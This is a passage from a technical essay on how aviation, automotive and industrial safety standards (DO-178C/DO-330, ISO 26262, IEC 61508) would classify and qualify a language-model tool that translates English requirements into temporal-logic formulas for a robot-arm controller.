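- Criterion 3 fits if the team keeps all its tests and claims credit only for the proof.
- Criterion 1 fits if the formula replaces the English as the official requirement. The Forum counts requirements among the outputs through which a tool can introduce an error, and programmers who worked from formula C could build an arm that stops late.

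Criterion 2 seems the best fit as long as the English stays in force. Pothon describes a similar case, in which a team generates its source code with one program, generates it again with another, and uses a third program to compare the results. The second version never flies and serves only as the reference for the comparison, so he classifies the second generator and the comparison program together as one verification tool. A translated formula is likewise only a reference against which the prover checks the controller.

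Pothon's guide to DO-330 also explains why criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3. DO-178C requires several verification steps so that one can catch what another misses, and a criterion 2 tool removes one of them. Here the team would be removing a particularly useful check, because a tester who writes tests from the English has to decide independently what "must stop" means, and might well fail an arm that takes thirty steps to stop.

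In the third use, a program generates the controller from the formula, or generates a monitor that watches the arm and cuts its power. A translation error then ends up in the operating software, which points to criterion 1 and, at level A, to TQL-1. The same reasoning applies to the monitor, although a developer might argue for criterion 2 or 3 because a monitor only detects errors. The monitor detects them in operation, as part of the software, and will let the arm stop late if its formula is C.

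Testing could remove the need for qualification even here. The Forum notes that aerospace projects typically use an unqualified compiler, because tests of the finished application verify the compiler's output. A team could argue the same for a generated controller if it writes the tests from the English rather than the formula. A certifier could still doubt that the tests are thorough enough, since the argument for verifying the controller formally was that tests cover only a few runs.

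### Tool confidence in cars

The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers tools in part 8, clause 11. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, describes how a team applies it. For each use of a tool, the team asks whether a tool failure could inject a safety-related fault into the product or prevent the team from detecting one. If neither is possible, the tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.

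The team then lists the ways the tool could fail and looks for steps elsewhere in the process that would prevent or detect each failure. The tool error detection level is TD1 if there is a high degree of confidence that these steps work, TD2 if there is a medium degree, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
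| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is misleading, because a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more confidence. At TCL1 the tool needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods:

- increased confidence from use
- evaluation of the tool's development process
- validation of the tool, mainly by testing it against its requirements
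- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard

ISO 26262 favours the last two routes for the most safety-critical functions in a car. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* lists four similar routes across industries and says that civil aviation accepts only verification of the tool itself.

DO-178C and ISO 26262 treat a reviewed formula differently. The criterion in DO-178C is whether anybody verifies the output. ISO 26262 also requires a judgment of how likely the verification is to work, although it describes the degrees of confidence in words, not percentages. A reviewer who notices 60% of wrong formulas would satisfy DO-178C on this point on paper, but could hardly justify "high" confidence under ISO 26262.

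| Use of the translator | DO-178C, level A | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts formulas, and people review all of them | No qualification | TI2, and TCL1 only if the reviews deserve high confidence |
| Supplies the property for a proof that replaces tests | TQL-4, if criterion 2 applies | TI2, and TCL3 unless something else checks the formula |
| Supplies the formula for a generated controller or monitor | TQL-1 | TI2, with a TCL that depends on tests written from the English |

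An assessor could dispute any entry in the last column, because each depends heavily on how finely the team describes the tool's failures. Wildmoser and colleagues suggest combining each part of the tool's output with words such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong". For the arm's formula, "too few operators" leads to D, which lacks the outer G. "Wrong operator" covers both B, which has U instead of W, and C, which has F. A realizability check detects B but not C, so a team that lists "wrong operator" as one failure might credit the check with detecting both. Wildmoser and colleagues met the same problem in practice, and they split any description that is too coarse to match with a check. They also admit that nobody can normally measure whether such a list is complete, because some of the tool's failures are unknown.

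A real robot cell would more likely come under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, or a standard derived from it. IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes: a T1 tool's output cannot contribute to the executable code, a T2 tool tests or verifies and could miss a defect, and a T3 tool's output contributes to the executable code directly or indirectly. A translator that supplies a property for a proof looks like T2, and one that supplies the formula for a generated controller looks like T3. A translator used for drafting is harder to classify. The standard lists requirements-support tools that generate no code as an example of T1, but a drafted formula contributes indirectly to the code if programmers work from it.

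### Moving the burden to the checks

All these rules allow a team to use a translator it has no particular reason to trust, as long as later checks catch the errors. The team then has to produce evidence for those checks instead of for the translator.

Qualifying a program that checks the translator's output, instead of the translator itself, is an established approach. DO-330's guidance lets a qualified tool verify the output of an unqualified one, and Pothon would usually put the checking tool at TQL-5. A program that evaluates a formula on a trace, or tests two formulas for equivalence, would suit this approach well because engineers can state exactly what it must do.

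In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated whether a team could qualify a small program that checks proof certificates and leave the model checker that produces them unqualified. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues report that this is feasible for the Kind 2 model checker. A translator can't produce such a certificate, so a person still has to compare its formula with the intended meaning.

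Qualification rules give little credit for using a second translator to check the first. Pothon argues that an unqualified tool gets no credit if nobody verifies its output, and that several such tools still get none, since n × 0 = 0. By this reasoning, ten language models that agree on a formula get no more credit than one, even though their agreement makes an error less likely. Cofer says that two independent model checkers that check each other's results would "probably" need qualification.

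Pothon sees one possible concession. At levels A and B, a team might qualify two dissimilar criterion 2 tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4, which would avoid having to document a model's internal workings. The team would have to show that the tools are unlikely to make the same error. DO-330's guidance suggests separate development or a different technical approach, and Pothon adds that the tools can't share code libraries. The shared errors described earlier would make this difficult to show for two language models. A language model and a rule-based parser would be a more convincing pair. This is Pothon's own view, as the Forum discussed dissimilar tools but couldn't agree and dropped the subject.

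AdaCore, which sells tools for safety-critical software, quotes DO-178C's distinction between analyses, which provide repeatable evidence of correctness, and reviews, which provide a qualitative assessment. When a person checks the translator's formulas, that check is a review, and the rule on tool qualification does not require the team to measure how many wrong formulas its reviewers catch.

To justify TD1, a team could measure how often a reviewer catches planted errors. If the reviewer catches all of 29 planted errors, the team can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 90%. The earlier target, for fifty requirements and a translator that gets 5% of them wrong, required a detection rate of 98%. To show that with the same confidence, the reviewer would have to catch all of 149 planted errors. Reviewers may catch some kinds of error far more often than others, and testing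 each kind separately would take 149 planted errors per kind.

### Compared with a qualified code generator

Engineers do qualify some tools that translate. A code generator turns a design model, such as a diagram of a control system, into source code, and a team that qualifies one can skip some of the checks on that code. Pothon's guide describes what the qualification rests on:

1. The tool's requirements contain every translation rule. A typical rule is that for a given model element, the generated code shall be a given sequence.
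2. People verify that the rules are correct.
3. Tests verify that the tool follows them, using input files that represent each class of permitted input.

The aim of qualifying a code generator is to ensure that "what is in the model is in the code". The generator isn't supposed to find mistakes in the model, just as a translator isn't supposed to find a missing requirement. Qualification works here because each element of the modelling language has an exact meaning. If two engineers disagree about a piece of generated code, they can settle it by looking up what the model element means.

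Even so, Pothon puts the effort close to that of developing the airborne software itself, and Cofer thinks a qualified code generator "does not buy you much". Criterion 1 applies to such a generator because the code it produces is part of the airborne software. LDRA's page places it under criterion 2, which would make qualification look easier, but this conflicts with the page's own statement of the criteria.

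English has no comparable list of rules. A team could require "until" to become W, which is right for the arm. But "the pump must run until the tank is full" might also mean that the tank will eventually be full, and then U is correct. The rule would need exceptions that depend on what the engineers meant. Without such a list, the only complete operational requirement for a translator is that the formula shall mean what the English means, and no test program can evaluate that.

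A statistical requirement would be easier to test, and Cofer's standard of equivalent confidence suggests one. Suppose that engineers get 10% of formulas wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, which leaves 4% of formulas wrong. An unreviewed translator would do at least as well as the process it replaces if it got at most 4% wrong, and calibration data could support that claim. But a certifier may not accept an operational requirement that allows 4% of outputs to be wrong, especially since most projects never estimate the error rate for people.

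Some of the other difficulties are easier to overcome. A language model may return a different formula each time, but a team needs to translate each requirement only once and can then store the formula under version control. The team can make tests of the translator repeatable by keeping the random sampling and the hardware fixed. Repeatability is less useful here than for a code generator, though, because a small change in wording can still change the result. A successful test on one sentence is therefore weak evidence that the translator will handle a similar one correctly.

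Version changes are also manageable. Under DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version stays the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse what to verify again. A provider may update a hosted model at any time, but a team can store an open model's weights and keep them unchanged. *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025) describes a comparable problem with LLVM, a widely used set of components for building compilers. LLVM is large, keeps evolving and has many configuration options, yet many vendors have qualified compilers based on it. Engineers can see which functions a change to LLVM affects, but retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on any input, so the team would have to repeat every test.

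Open-ended input needs a different design, such as the rule-based parser for restricted English described earlier. The parser's input language has exact rules, so a team could qualify the parser as it would a code generator. A language model that rephrased requirements into restricted English would again be drafting, and a person who didn't know LTL could review its sentences.

DO-330 gives some credit for service experience, but this is weaker evidence for a translator than for most tools. Pothon describes how a record of use may show that a later verification step never finds errors, which can justify dropping that step. If a proof tool and a set of tests both rely on translated formulas, a record without errors could mean that the formulas are good or that weak ones passed unnoticed.

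### Guidance written for AI

The aviation and automotive communities have begun to address language models directly. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the SAE World Congress, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examine possible uses of language models throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. They classify each use by how autonomously the model works, how much impact its output has, and how observable the resulting artifacts are. They also compare the safeguards with those for traditional engineering automation. They conclude that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of development risk without appropriate safeguards, and they discuss why engineers may trust such tools too much or reject them without good reason.

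A translator that only drafts formulas for review carries less risk, by their first two measures, than one that feeds a controller generator. Observability is harder to judge because anyone on the project can read formula C and still miss its flaw.

Their paper offers guidelines and isn't a standard. The standards on AI mostly deal with AI inside the product. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and SAE and the European body EUROCAE have been developing a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft products that contain machine learning. Standards of this kind would cover a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers use a translator only during development, and the formula it produces contains no machine learning, so the ordinary rules on tools remain more relevant.

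A system can need both. If the arm's *open* signal came from a neural network that processes camera images instead of from a door switch, the network would be AI inside the product, and the translator that wrote the formula containing that signal would still be a tool.
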